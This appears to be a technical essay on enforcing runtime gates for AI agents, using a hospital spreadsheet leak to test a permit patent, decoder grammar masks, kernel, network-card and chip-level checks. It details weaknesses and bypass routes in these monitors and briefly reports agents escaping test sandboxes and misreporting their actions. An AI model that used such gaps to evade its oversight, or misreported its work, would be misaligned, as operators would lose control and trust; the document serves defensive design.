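The freshness requirement applies only to the log's head, not to the agent. Because the log never deletes anything, last year's version of the agent is still in it, and an inclusion proof for that version succeeds against today's head. Claim 1 does not require the gate to check whether a later entry has replaced the one it found. If the hospital discovered a flaw in its agent and deployed a corrected version, the flawed version could still pass the log check if an administrator reloaded it. To prevent this, a builder would need to add a version check.

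A log also exposes problems only if people read it. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how a certificate authority issued twelve certificates for one of the company's best-known addresses without permission. The first dated from February 2024, but Cloudflare learned of them only around the start of September 2025, from outside reports. If an unapproved agent appeared in the hospital's log, its inclusion proof would still be valid, and only someone who compared the log with the list of approved agents would notice.

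Claim 1 also doesn't specify who runs the log. A dishonest operator could show the hospital one history and an auditor another. Lee addresses this with a second, independent log (claim 4) and signatures from outside witnesses (claim 6), but both are dependent claims, so a product can fall under the patent with a single log run by its vendor.

### Licence, signatures and permit

Once the log checks pass, the licensing gate checks the agent's licence tier, a named class of use such as "Alpha" or "Beta". It then checks for an m-of-n quorum, which means valid signatures from at least m of n designated signers. If the quorum is two of three, one corrupt administrator can't obtain a permit alone, and the hospital can keep working when one signer is away.

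If everything passes, the system issues a permit and records it in the ledger. Lee's specification includes a sample permit, valid for five minutes. It carries a signature, the licence tier, identifiers for the log head and the agent's record, and an "audience", which identifies who may use the permit, in this case one agent, one customer and one mission.

The permit also carries a nonce (an unpredictable number used once) and a counter that only goes up. An attacker who records an approval and resubmits it will present a nonce the gate has already received and an outdated counter value. The pair also stops two programs from using one approval at the same time. Claim 1 requires the gate to attach such a pair to each evaluation, and claim 23 also requires it to reject a reused pair.

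There are five possible outcomes, and only ALLOW lets the action go ahead. ALLOW means every check passed and the agent has its permit. HOLD means something is still missing, such as a recent log head, and the request lapses if the missing item never arrives. QUARANTINE is for suspected tampering or unusual behaviour and calls for an investigation. DENY refuses the request, for instance because a permit has expired. ESCALATE sends the request to arbitration.

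Lee's definitions of the other four overlap. One assigns DENY to a request with too few signatures, while another lists waiting for signatures as a reason for HOLD. Both block the action, but the builder's choice between them determines whether the hospital's clerk waits a minute or has to start again.

### The hospital's email

Suppose the hospital installs a gate that has only the features claim 1 requires, and its permit times match those in Lee's example. At 14:05 the clerk asks the agent to send the month's cardiology figures to the consultant, and the agent attaches the spreadsheet with four hundred patients' records.

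The vault fetches the latest signed head, confirms that it is fresh, and checks that the agent's record is in the log. A hidden instruction in a document may have caused the mistake, but it didn't change the agent's code or model, so the fingerprint still matches the one from deployment. The licence is valid, the approval has signatures from two of the three signers' keys, and the agent receives its permit at 14:05:12. The agent presents the permit's identifier, and the spreadsheet goes to the consultant's private account. The gate has worked as claimed, without reading the address or opening the attachment.

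The permit remains a problem even if somebody inspects the first email. The agent could obtain the permit for a harmless message to the records office at 14:06, then send the spreadsheet at 14:09. The sample permit has no field for a recipient, an attachment or any other detail of the action, so it covers both messages. The nonce and counter don't prevent this, because they belong to the evaluation that produced the permit. Lee writes that the agent needs the identifier for "subsequent actions", and the plural allows one evaluation to cover several. According to the specification, the design reduces the gap between a check and the action, but with this permit the gap can be almost five minutes.

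The signers could close it if they looked at each email, but claim 1 requires them to confirm the agent's licence authority, not to see what the agent is about to do. If the agent needed a new permit every five minutes, they would have to sign 96 in an eight-hour day. Two people might review that many for a while, but a hospital would more likely let their keys sign automatically.

Lee's specification also lists a fuller sequence of ten steps. Two of them, checking the vault's attestation and comparing the agent's action with its mission, would come before the permit here but are not in Claim 1.

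### What claim 1 requires

Stripped of its names, claim 1 requires the following:

1. The system records the agent's logic in an append-only log, and a read-only vault checks that the record is present under a fresh head.
2. A licensing gate checks the licence tier and an m-of-n quorum.
3. The system issues a short-lived permit and records it. Without a valid permit, no device input or output and no network traffic may proceed.
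4. The system enforces this in a driver, in a device's firmware or in a hypervisor.

Nothing on this list tests whether an action is ethical, lawful or harmful. Claim 3 adds the comparison of the agent's purpose with its mission, and claim 16 adds "moral drift". Both are dependent claims, so a product can omit these features and still infringe claim 1.

In the description, by contrast, all of the agent's outputs pass through the purpose check, and Lee repeatedly names it among the components that decide whether the gate opens. The claim and the description can properly differ in this way. Claim 1 uses the word "comprising", which in patent law leaves room for extra features, so it covers products with or without a purpose check. The hospital therefore cannot tell from the patent number on a brochure whether the product checks purpose.

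The Scroll Ethics Filter, the component closest to an ethics gate in the ordinary sense, has an even smaller role. It sits at the final output, where it can look for patterns and attach labels. Lee calls it optional and "evidence-only", which elsewhere in the patent means that a component adds to the audit record without changing the gate's decision. Lee also writes that it may filter or redact output where policy permits, but the description doesn't explain how an evidence-only component could do that. None of the 26 claims mentions the filter.

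### Three hooks and no new chip

The claim requires only one of the title's "driver, firmware, and hypervisor gateways". The driver can check for a permit before it rings the accelerator's doorbell or adds work to its queue. The firmware can check before the device starts the work. The hypervisor can check when a virtual machine hands control back to it (a VM exit) or sends network traffic.

A driver and a hypervisor are both software. The read-only vault needs protection from the rest of the machine, but Lee's definition includes a TEE, a secure element or a measured start-up sequence, all available in servers sold today. A vendor could therefore satisfy claim 1 with a modified driver and the features of an existing processor. The patent also covers gates with special circuits but doesn't require them. An administrator who can replace a driver may be able to remove the check by doing so.

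Whether the gate can stop the email depends on the choice of hook. A check at the accelerator's doorbell can stop the model from writing the next word, but it can't stop an email that the model has already written, because the email leaves through the network card. Claim 1 requires a permit before any network traffic, yet it allows enforcement at a point that network traffic never passes through. How a court would resolve that is uncertain. A hospital that wants to control email should ask for the network version of the hypervisor hook or another check on the outgoing network path.

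Meridian Verity Group, which markets the design, makes stronger claims for it than the patent does. Its *Patents & licensing* describes the three hooks as "non-bypassable", a word that appears in none of the patent's claims. Its sales presentation *Verifier → Permit → Fail-Closed Gateways for Agentic AI Execution* (2026) applies the term to a longer list of places, including the agent's own software, where a check is in the same environment as the program it is supposed to restrain. The company's later presentation, *HALTSEAL Outreach Apex Deck*, more frankly describes a check in the agent's software as a fast way to run a pilot and firmware as the "hard boundary".

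The sales presentation also outlines a live demonstration in six scenes. The system refuses an agent without a permit, blocks an attempt to go around the gate through a local proxy, issues a permit, lets network traffic through, and then refuses again after someone revokes the permit and after it expires. These are useful tests of the permit mechanism, but none of them shows an agent with a valid permit trying to do something harmful.

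The demonstration appears to enforce permits in the operating system's network code, which the presentation lists separately from the driver, firmware and hypervisor. Claim 1, read literally, doesn't include that location. According to Meridian Verity Group's *NOVACOV • Agentic AI execution control*, a customer's pilot begins in a sandbox in weeks three to six, and enforcement moves to the driver, firmware or hypervisor only in weeks seven to twelve. A hospital that tries the product in the first month may be testing something the patent doesn't describe.

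### What the description leaves undefined

The purpose check could in principle have caught the spreadsheet, but the patent doesn't fully explain how it works. Lee's mission template has three parts: a "symbolic intention tree", a "temporal purpose vector" and "semantic clauses". The glossary lists them without defining any of them, and the specification has no sample template. An engine "computes constraint satisfaction" to make the comparison, but it isn't clear what form an email would have to take before the engine could compare it with a tree, or how close a match has to be.

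An engineer could fill this gap in several ways, with very different results. If the template contained a clause such as "attachments with patient names may go only to hospital addresses", and a reliable tool labelled the attachments, the check would stop the spreadsheet. If the template instead tested whether the email served the agent's mission, the spreadsheet might well pass, because the clerk asked for cardiology figures to be sent to the consultant.

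The behavioural profile in claim 2 is defined more firmly but measures the wrong things for this purpose. It consists of a category of behaviour, timing information, the type of instruction and an "entropy-slope metric". That metric tracks whether the words in a passage are becoming more or less predictable. A table of diagnoses and a table of monthly totals could easily have the same slope. Lee suggests that the profile may also include a risk score for the type of action, which sounds more useful, but gives no method for calculating one.

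The profile then has to be compared with the record from deployment. Lee's gate refuses a request only if the deviation exceeds a set amount. A fingerprint can't measure deviation because it only shows whether two things match, so the record must contain reference values for normal behaviour. The description doesn't explain where these values come from, or how to derive them from an agent whose behaviour depends on a neural network with billions of parameters.

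For the drift monitor, Lee suggests a weighted sum or an exponential moving average, which gives recent events more weight than older ones. Suppose the hospital counts each mismatch as 1 and each acceptable output as 0, and updates the index like this:

new index = 0.9 × old index + 0.1 × latest result

If the index starts at zero, one mismatch raises it to 0.1, and three in a row raise it to 0.27. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor would suspend the agent after the fourth. These numbers are only an illustration, since under the patent the operator chooses the actual values. But any average of this kind detects a run of small departures better than a single serious one, because an email containing four hundred patients' records still counts as one mismatch.

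Lee reports no measurements, including how long the checks take, how often they stop legitimate work or how many attacks they block. The drift score of 0.07 and replay score of 0.02 in the sample ledger entry only illustrate the format. In the section on "latency budgets", Lee says only that operators can adjust the age limit and the number of signatures to balance speed against assurance.

### The earlier patent

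The USPTO granted Lee another patent, US 12,602,481 B1, a week before it issued this one. Lee had filed that application in April 2025. The newer patent is a continuation, a later application that builds on the same disclosure with different claims. The two patents have nearly identical descriptions, but their broadest claims differ.

| Requirement | Claim 1 of 12,602,481 (earlier) | Claim 1 of 12,608,476 (later) |
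|---|---|---|
| Record in a log, with a fresh head | Yes | Yes |
| Behavioural profile of each request | Yes | No, only in claim 2 |
| Check of purpose against mission | Yes | No, only in claim 3 |
| Licence tier and m-of-n signatures | Yes | Yes |
| Permit before later actions | Yes | Yes |
| Check before device or network activity | No, only in claim 10 | Yes |
| Driver, firmware or hypervisor hook | No, only in claim 22 | Yes |
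| "Moral drift" monitor | No, only in claim 4 | No, only in claim 16 |

Lee dropped the purpose check from the main claim, perhaps because a claim with fewer requirements covers more products. Lee also added the low-level hooks, perhaps because naming a specific point in the machine helps a claim pass the eligibility test. The description in both patents states that the gate's mechanisms "alter the operation of the computer itself", which seems aimed at the same test.

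The two patents cover different products. The earlier claim requires a purpose check, and the later one requires a low-level hook. A driver-level gate that never considers purpose could therefore fall under only the later claim, while a gate in the agent's own software that does consider purpose could fall under only the earlier one. No independent claim in either patent requires both features, although the title and description would lead most buyers to expect them together. Both are required only where a dependent claim adds the missing one.

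### What the design gets right

Lee's design is a sound way to control which agents may act at all, and much of it would improve the hospital's gate. It rightly blocks agents by default. If the log is unreachable, the vault crashes or a signature is missing, the agent gets no permit and nothing leaves the building. Many real systems let the action proceed when a check fails, because their builders would rather accept a risk than an interruption.

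Short-lived permits limit the damage from theft. An attacker who copies one has at most five minutes to use it, and less if somebody revokes it. If the permit's signature also covers the expiry time, the audience and the counter, as claim 11 requires, the attacker can't extend it or transfer it to another agent. The quorum protects against a single dishonest administrator, which few software gates do. If someone swaps the hospital's agent for a modified copy, the copy's fingerprint won't be in the log, so the copy can't act.

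After the email to the consultant, the records would also let an investigator establish which version of the agent was running, who had approved it and when the permit was issued, with good grounds to trust the answers. Lee also proposes introducing the gate in stages. At first it only keeps records, then it begins to require permits, and finally it adds the stop signal for all machines. A hospital could use the first stage to find out how much legitimate work the gate would have blocked.

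Other engineers have proposed similar designs. *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) proposes recording each decision to allow, refuse or challenge an agent's action. The record is made before the action starts and is tied to the exact bytes of the request. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) has the user sign the limits of the agent's authority and publish them in an append-only log before the agent runs. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF, so they show interest in the approach but not IETF endorsement.

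Lee has since addressed the permit's main weakness in a third patent, US 12,640,933 B1. Its owner, Gate of Remembrance LLC (2026), gives the patent's date as May 26, 2026 in a disclosure to the IETF. Justia's *Operational permit-receipt gate (ORPRG)* reproduces the claims. In claim 1, the gate first puts the request into a standard form, so that trivial formatting differences don't matter, and computes a fingerprint of the result. The permit must match that fingerprint. It must also belong to a compatible version of the policy, which makes it harder to bring back an outdated rule.

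Under this scheme, a permit for a message to the records office would not cover the spreadsheet sent three minutes later if the standard form includes the recipient and the attachment. If the form left out the attachment, the agent could swap one file for another without changing the fingerprint. Lee (2026), in *Permit Receipts for Permit-Before-Commit Authorization of AI-Agent and Workload External Effects*, warns about this kind of substitution and recommends testing the standard form across different implementations. Lee also mentions a test version of the checking software, described as synthetic and not for production use.

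The same draft is more cautious than the marketing. Lee writes that a software library for checking permits "alone cannot prove deployment non-bypassability", because an operator also has to close every other route to the outside world. Lee also says the protocol cannot ensure that the policy is correct or that the model is aligned. Even if a permit is tied to one exact email, the hospital has to supply the rule for deciding whether the spreadsheet should get one.

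## Where in the execution path the check can sit

To check the hospital's email, a gate needs the recipient's identity and the spreadsheet's contents, which are available at only some points on the execution path. People who might tamper with the gate can also reach only some points. The table follows the path from the model's choice of words to the outside world.

| Position | Information available | What a check can stop | Who can change or avoid the check | The hospital's email at this point |
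|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token selection in the model's decoder | The text so far and a score for every possible next token | Any wording that a grammar excludes | Whoever runs the inference program | A recipient's address and a file name, one token at a time |
| Application | The tool call, the conversation and the attached file | A single action | Developers, the administrator and sometimes the agent | Recipient and patient records, both readable |
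| Operating system or sandbox | Programs, files and connections | A file read, a program or a connection | The administrator, or an attacker who breaks into the kernel | A program that read a spreadsheet and contacted the mail server |
| Driver or hypervisor | Jobs for the accelerator, or a virtual machine's traffic | A job, a virtual machine or its traffic | The server's administrator (driver) or the cloud operator (hypervisor) | Arrays of numbers, then packets |
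| Accelerator | Numbers to multiply | Computation | The chipmaker, who signs the firmware, and an owner with physical access | Matrix multiplications that finish before the email leaves |
| Network card | Addresses, ports and sizes, plus content if the card decrypts it | A connection, or all of the server's traffic | Whoever manages the card | Encrypted packets bound for the mail server |
| Bus to a physical actuator | The speed, force or dose in a command | A single movement | The device's maker and maintenance staff | Nothing, because email does not go this way |

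Lower down the table, fewer people can alter the check, but the check has less information about what the data means. An administrator can edit an application in a minute but cannot rewrite an accelerator's signed firmware. However, the accelerator receives only numbers, without context such as the consultant's address, which the application has. The last row is an exception because a command to a motor already contains the speed and force that a safety rule would mention. A check next to the motor can therefore be hard to alter and still have the information it needs.

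### Inside the decoder

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The decoder, a part of the inference program, turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Grammar-constrained decoding runs just before the pick and removes every token that would break a set of written rules.

Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, builds a gate on this technique. The design compiles the policy into a finite automaton, which is a fixed set of states with permitted moves between them. At each step, the program uses the text so far to find the current state, looks up which tokens may come next, and adjusts the scores:

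new score = old score, if the grammar allows the token

new score = −∞, if it does not

The decoder converts scores to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A forbidden token's score is set to −∞, and *e* to the power of −∞ is zero, so the token has zero probability however high its original score was.

In Sharma's example, a regulator cuts the maximum children's dose of the cancer drug vincristine from 1.5 to 0.75 milligrams per square metre of body surface. Suppose, for simplicity, that each token is one character and that doses have two decimal places. The first character must then be 0, so the agent cannot write "1.5", and the second must be a decimal point. The third can be anything from 0 to 7. After "0.7" the last digit can only be 0 to 5, but after "0.6" it can be any digit.

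The mask doesn't make the model recalculate the dose, though. A model that ranked 1.5 highest will pick from whatever remains, which might be 0.75 or 0.15, and 0.15 is permitted but could leave the child's cancer undertreated. Sharma's design can also deny an action or escalate it to a person, and the grammar should always leave those options open.

For the hospital's email, the grammar could require every recipient's address to end in the hospital's own domain. The agent could then not write the consultant's private address, which would stop this leak, although the model might substitute a colleague's address. The attachment is harder to check because the tool call contains only the file name, not the patients' names inside the file. The agent could also paste the records into the body of a message, where any usable grammar has to allow ordinary prose. Sharma accepts this limit. Because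 the grammar enforces only form, a harmful action in the correct form goes ahead and even gets a signed record of compliance.

The rules themselves are also limited. Sharma proposes writing policies as context-free grammars, which can describe brackets nested to any depth. A finite automaton can't track unlimited nesting, so converting a grammar into one works only if the builder caps the depth. That is reasonable for tool calls, and Sharma expects clinical policies to need between 100 and 10,000 states. But combining independent rules can multiply their states, so three rules with 100 states each need a million in the worst case.

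How well the mask resists tampering depends on where it runs, and the paper describes two arrangements. In the system diagram, an untrusted GPU sends its scores to the main processor, where a program inside a TEE applies the mask and picks the token. Even a tampered-with model could then produce only permitted text. In the threat model, however, the GPU applies the mask, using a list of allowed tokens that the TEE prepares in advance. If the GPU is untrusted, whoever controls it can ignore the list. A builder should use the first arrangement or extend the TEE to the GPU.

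Sharma's main aim is to get new rules into force quickly. Sharma imagines 5,000 medical agents that each make 100 recommendations an hour. If the hospital takes 14 days to adopt a new dose limit, the agents make 168 million recommendations under the old limit. In EHV, a new rule may have to wait until the gate next renews its attestation, but the gate does this every 60 seconds, so the figure falls to about 8,200. The paper's target of less than a millisecond applies to checking each token, not to putting a new rule into force.

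The evidence so far is a check of the design's logic. Sharma specified the system in TLA+, a language for describing how systems change from one state to another, and a program explored all 324 distinct states of a small version. It found none in which a forbidden action received permission. However, the model contained only three actions, and one was already labelled "unsafe". The result supports the decision procedure but does not show that a real grammar would recognise an unsafe dose. The paper has no timings from real hardware.

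A hospital that rents its model over the internet doesn't run the decoder, so it would have to ask the provider to apply the grammar and trust that the provider did.

### The application and the operating system

Once the model has written the tool call, the agent's software has everything it needs to apply the hospital's rule. It can read the recipient's address, open the spreadsheet, find the birth dates and stop this one email without affecting any other.

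In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) propose a gateway at this position that can permit, deny or modify an action, or escalate it to a person. The clerk only meant to send the month's figures, so the gateway could modify the message by removing the names and birth dates and let the rest through, though rare diagnoses might still identify somebody. The design also includes a "sidecar" mode, in which the software watches traffic without intercepting it, so it can report the leak but not prevent it. The design is conceptual and nobody has tested it.

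Many people and programs can reach software at this level. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi describe a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, an open-source program that passes requests between applications and AI models. The attackers inserted malicious code into two released versions and stole credentials from thousands of organisations. If the hospital had built its gate into that program, the attackers would have controlled the gate.

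The operating system has more authority than the agent, so the agent can't remove a check there by editing its own files. *Enchant Your AI and APIs with eBPF Magic* (Finneran, 2026) demonstrates one way to add such a check using eBPF, which lets an engineer run small programs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Finneran uses eBPF to filter prompts, cap the number of tokens and restrict which kernel operations an agent can request, without changing the agent's code.

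At the kernel, the leak appears as a program reading the cardiology spreadsheet and then a program connecting to the hospital's mail server. The kernel can refuse either, but the agent does both in its normal work. The connection doesn't reveal the recipient, because all the hospital's email goes through the same server. The consultant's address is inside the message, which the mail program has usually encrypted before the kernel handles it.

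A stricter rule could forbid any program that has read patient files from opening a connection afterwards. This would block the spreadsheet, but it would also block the agent from sending a legitimate report to the records office, because the two look alike at this level.

### The driver, the hypervisor and the accelerator

The driver can withhold the accelerator's doorbell (the signal that a job is ready), which is one of the three hooks in Lee's patent. A check there can use the job's size and the identity of the program that submitted it, but the text has already been converted into arrays of numbers.

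A hypervisor can cut off a virtual machine's network traffic even after an attacker has taken over everything inside that machine. It handles packets rather than emails, though in principle it could also search the virtual machine's memory for the text of the message. If the hospital turns on confidential computing, the hardware encrypts that memory and the hypervisor can no longer search it for the text. This encryption protects a gate inside the virtual machine from the cloud operator, but it leaves a gate in the hypervisor with less information.

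In NVIDIA's description, GPUs run the model and generate tokens, while CPUs run the tools, prepare the prompts and validate the outputs. Sending an email is a tool call, so it happens on the CPU after the accelerator has finished its part. Nothing in the accelerator's arithmetic identifies a recipient or shows that the text will become an action.

Stopping the chip because of the clerk's email could also interrupt a radiologist's work, since a server often processes several users' requests in one batch. The hospital could run a second model on the accelerator to classify the first one's output, but the server would load that classifier as a program, and the server's administrator could replace it. Circuits in the chip are better suited to rules that don't depend on content, such as a requirement that the chip have a valid licence to run.

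### The network card

The email reaches the network card as a stream of packets. If the card has a DPU, a check can run on a processor separate from the server's own. NVIDIA gives customers who rent a server no access to its DPU's management functions, so an attacker who takes over the rented system doesn't automatically control the card.

The simplest check on a card is a layer 4 firewall, which filters traffic by address, port number and connection state. Such firewalls don't use the content, so they also work on encrypted traffic, as NVIDIA points out about its own version. The hospital could use one to block every route out of the server except the one to the mail server, so the agent could no longer use a one-line command to upload the spreadsheet to a website. But the firewall could not distinguish the email to the consultant from an email to the records office, since both go to the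 mail server.

One way around this is to judge the email in the application and enforce the decision lower in the execution path. A gate in the application reads the message and issues a permit containing the message's fingerprint, as in Lee's third patent, and a lower check blocks any message without a matching permit. The lower check doesn't have to evaluate the medical content. If it is on the card, it has to decrypt the message to compute the fingerprint, so a separately managed mail server may be an easier place for it. In either location, someone who controls the application's gate can still sign a permit for an email that should be blocked.

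The alternative is to let the card decrypt the traffic and apply the rule itself, as NVIDIA's new system does.

### NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform

The nearest thing to a runtime gate from a major chipmaker is NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, a reference design that other companies can build from. NVIDIA (2026) announced it on September 28, after several AI companies had reported that agents broke out of their test environments and, in some cases, misreported what they had done. The platform pairs OpenShell, a sandbox that runs on the server's Vera CPUs, with Sentry, a second check that runs on the network card, a BlueField-4 DPU. In October NVIDIA expanded the design into the OpenShell Reference Architecture. According to *Nvidia's Berlin GTC* (Patrizio, 2026), the expanded design also includes the Vera Rubin systems that do the models' computation.

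Both halves consist of several programs. Sentry uses DOCA, NVIDIA's software for its DPUs. Two of the DOCA components in the table, Vault and Flow, belong to the wider security package for the same card.

| Component | What it enforces | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenShell sandbox | Which files and networks an agent can reach | Software in the server's operating system |
| OpenShell supervisor | Which requests may leave, and which passwords they may use | Software on the server, outside the sandbox |
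| OpenShell gateway | Nothing directly; it distributes policies to many sandboxes | Software |
| OpenShell policy prover | Nothing at runtime; it checks a policy's permissions | Software |
| DOCA Tower | Which of an agent's requests to models, tools and data may pass | Software on the card |
| DOCA Argus | Nothing directly; it supplies facts about running programs | Software on the card that reads the server's memory |
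| DOCA Vault | Which program may open, read or write which file | The card, in the path to storage |
| DOCA Flow | Which network connections may exist | Rules that run in the card's packet-processing circuits |

OpenShell's sandbox limits also apply to any code the agent writes and any program it starts. For common types of web request, NVIDIA's supervisor can let the agent read from a service but block it from writing to that service. In an earlier description of OpenShell, NVIDIA says the rules examine the program making the request, the destination, the method and the path.

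That is precise, but it may not be enough for the email. Suppose the agent sends mail by posting a message to the "send" address of the hospital's mail service. The program, destination, method and path are then the same whether the message goes to the consultant or the records office, and only the body of the request differs. The hospital can fix this in the mail service instead of the gate, by setting up one address that accepts only internal recipients and another for outside mail, and giving the agent access only to the first. Internal and outside mail then have different paths.

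The policy prover helps find mistakes in the rules. An organisation sets an outer boundary, for instance that agents may contact only hospital servers. If somebody later adds a file-sharing service to a policy, the prover can produce an action that crosses the boundary, such as an upload to that service. A proof that the policy stays within the boundary covers only permissions, so an agent can still misuse a permission it is supposed to have.

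**Sentry.** DOCA Tower runs on the network card and answers the agent's encrypted connection in place of the real destination. It decrypts the request and tests it against rules written for Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source rule engine (NVIDIA, 2026). Permitted traffic can then continue to its destination. A check on the network card can therefore read the content of requests, which avoids the usual trade-off between protecting a check and giving it access to meaning.

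In the reference design, the agent runs on one machine and the model on another, and the BlueField-4 card sits on the only path between them. The model's reply, including the tool call that names the consultant and the spreadsheet, therefore passes through the card before the agent can act on it. With a suitable rule, Tower could stop the email before the agent creates it. The card can also disable the agent by cutting it off from its model.

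DOCA Argus adds context by reading the server's memory directly, without any software on the server. It works out which version of Linux is running, finds the kernel's list of programs and compares each program's fingerprint with an approved list. If somebody replaced the agent's code, Sentry could refuse the agent's requests for that reason. NVIDIA says the card's monitoring and enforcement continue even if attackers control the server. This is plausible for rules that depend only on traffic through the card, but less certain for rules that depend on Argus, because an attacker who controls the kernel may be able to falsify the memory that Argus reads.

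DOCA Vault has a similar gap in the hospital's case. It presents networked storage to the server as a local drive, so every request to open a file passes through the card. This works for the spreadsheet, but when the agent queries the patient database, the database program opens the files, and that program is authorized to open them.

NVIDIA says Sentry enforces rules in silicon, but also calls it a software framework. Both descriptions are accurate, though a buyer could misread the first. The card is physically separate from the server, and dedicated circuits run the firewall rules and, on such cards, some of the encryption. Tetrate's *Doubling Envoy Throughput on NVIDIA BlueField* illustrates the split between circuits and software on the previous generation of the card. Tetrate moved the encryption for Envoy, an open-source network proxy, into the card's circuits and raised one core's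 throughput from 6.6 to 13.6 gigabits per second. It did not change the part of Envoy that applies rules to content. NVIDIA built Tower on Envoy, so a rule about recipients or patient records would run as a program on the card's processor, and an administrator of the card could change it.

This is convenient when the hospital signs a new contract, but it raises the size problem from the 1972 reference monitor again, because Envoy and a general rule engine are far too large for anyone to examine every case. Sentry can also use AI models to classify the agent's messages, which makes a complete analysis even harder.

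Those classifiers can work inline, where traffic waits for their decision, or out of band, where it doesn't. NVIDIA says that Sentry can contain a misbehaving agent within milliseconds, but a 50-kilobyte spreadsheet needs only half a microsecond to cross a link at the card's top speed of 800 gigabits per second. Emailing it takes longer because the mail server has to reply, but an out-of-band classifier may still quarantine the agent just after the records have gone. The hospital therefore needs an inline rule for any action it can't undo, such as sending an email.

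The claim that the card is on the only path also depends on the wiring. WWT, which installs such systems, notes that traffic on InfiniBand, a network often used for training large models, goes through other cards and not directly through BlueField-4. Argus can report on that traffic but is not in its path. Before relying on Sentry, the hospital should ask for a diagram of every cable and network card in the server.

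OpenShell is already available. Campus Technology's *NVIDIA Intros Open Source Tools for Building and Deploying AI Agents* (2026) reported in March that anyone could download it from GitHub and run it on an ordinary NVIDIA-equipped PC, while many of the other products in the same announcement would come "when-and-if-available". NVIDIA's December 1 press release lists IBM, Palantir and ServiceNow among the companies that have adopted it.

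Sentry, the hardware half, is newer. NVIDIA has published its reference design and a technical description, but OpenShell doesn't require a BlueField-4 card, so the list of OpenShell adopters doesn't show that anyone runs Sentry in production. NVIDIA said it expected storage systems built around the card in the second half of 2026. A hospital could try OpenShell this week, but for Sentry it should ask the supplier for a delivery date and the name of a customer who already uses it. In the meantime, it should assume that the server's administrator can switch the gate off.

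### The bus to a machine, and the BPU

If the hospital's agent also controlled an infusion pump, a check on the connection to the pump could cap the flow rate whatever the model wrote. The check would compare two numbers, much like the speed limits in Reichwein's robot example, and would need no access to the conversation. NVIDIA has a separate safety system for robots, Halos, and offers its core software to registered developers in early access. Neither the pump check nor Halos would help with the spreadsheet, because it never becomes a physical command.

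BRIK64's *Hardware that says no* proposes a check on a different bus, the PCIe connection that links an accelerator to the rest of the computer. Its BRIK Processing Unit (BPU) would be a card between the accelerator and the server's input and output. The card would receive a short description of each action, run it through fixed circuits and return ALLOW or BLOCK. A BLOCK would end the transfer on the bus. The circuits would have no firmware, so an attacker could not reprogram them the way an administrator could reprogram Tower.

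A check on the bus from the accelerator is not well suited to stopping an email. Only tokens or scores cross that bus, and the server's main processor later sends the email without involving the accelerator. To stop the email, the BPU would also have to control the path to the network.

*A $10 Chip That Makes AI Harm Impossible* (BRIK64, 2026) gives an example in which an agent tries to email a budget spreadsheet to an outside partner. An "Action Translator" first turns the request into a few values, such as sensitivity 2 and trust 1, which the chip then compares with the policy. In a hospital, this would leave the difficult work to the translator, which would have to open the spreadsheet, recognise the patients' records and rate them as sensitive. If it rated them 0, the chip would correctly apply the policy to the wrong number and allow the email. BRIK64 doesn't explain how the translator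 works or where it runs. If it is a program on the server, anyone who controls the server can choose the values.

BRIK64's threat model is consistent with this. The BPU is meant to protect against a misaligned or manipulated model, but not against a compromised host operating system or a malicious person with physical access. These exclusions cover the administrator and the owner, against whom a separate chip would be most useful. NVIDIA's claim for BlueField-4 is broader because it includes protection against attackers who have taken over the host.

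BRIK64 also promises to certify each policy before loading it, using a measure called Φc. On the product page, a value of 1 means that every input leads to either ALLOW or BLOCK. That is a useful guarantee against a circuit that hangs or gives no answer, but a policy that allowed everything would also satisfy it. The article uses the same symbol for the result of a single action, where 1 means ALLOW. If both definitions held, every certified policy would allow every action, so at least one of them needs correcting.

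The product page labels the BPU a concept, although the article says of the hardware, "We built it." The page's roadmap starts with software, followed by a reconfigurable chip in 12 to 18 months and dedicated silicon in 24 to 36. Customers can now use only a compiler that turns policies into Rust, JavaScript or Python code. That code runs in the application, on the same processor as the agent's software, where BRIK64 itself warns that a check "can be disabled".

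## What kind of rule a gate can decide

Even a well-placed gate needs a rule that it can apply correctly before the action takes effect, using the information available at that moment. Some rules cannot be applied this way on any hardware. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules are impossible to enforce for any mechanism that monitors a program step by step and halts it when the next step would break the rule. Reference monitors, firewalls and most hardware protections work this way.

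### What a halting monitor can enforce

A run is everything a system does from start to finish. A halting monitor observes one run and can't compare it with other possible runs. It has to halt the system at a violation even if a later step might repair it, because the system might stop before then. It also has to act after a finite number of steps.

Schneider proves that a monitor with these limits can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens". To define them exactly, let R be the set of runs that obey the rule, s any run, and s[..i] the first i steps of s. The rule is a safety property if, for every s:

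if s is not in R, then for some i, no run that begins with s[..i] is in R

Every violation therefore becomes irreversible at a definite moment. For the rule "patient records never go to an outside address", that moment is when the agent sends the email, and a gate can halt the agent just before it does.

"Every disclosure eventually appears in the hospital's register" is a different kind of rule, because a violation is never certain. After the email has gone, the entry could still come tomorrow. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can block everything the seller does except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can do nothing. The hospital could get most of what it wants by rewriting its rule as "no disclosure leaves before the register has an entry for it", which is a safety property.

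The rule "No email reveals anything about an individual patient" also falls outside the class. Whether a total of 41 heart operations reveals something about one patient depends on what the total would have been without that patient, and the monitor never observes a run without that patient. It can only enforce a stricter rule that implies the one the hospital wants, such as a ban on all figures, and the stricter rule will also block harmless emails.

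A monitor can't enforce every safety property. "No doctor waits more than 30 seconds for a record" has a clear moment of violation, but halting the program can't prevent it because time keeps passing. Halting would work if the rule counted program steps instead of seconds.

Under the theory, a useless gate can also count as enforcing a rule. Halting more runs never violates a safety property, so a gate that blocks every email enforces the hospital's rule perfectly. A buyer therefore has to check what a gate lets through as well as what it stops.

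Schneider describes these monitors as automata that change state as they observe each step. One example enforces "no Send after FileRead" with two states. In the starting state, the program may do anything, but reading a file moves the automaton to the second state, where the program may do anything except send. If the program then tries to send, the automaton has no permitted move, so the monitor halts the program.

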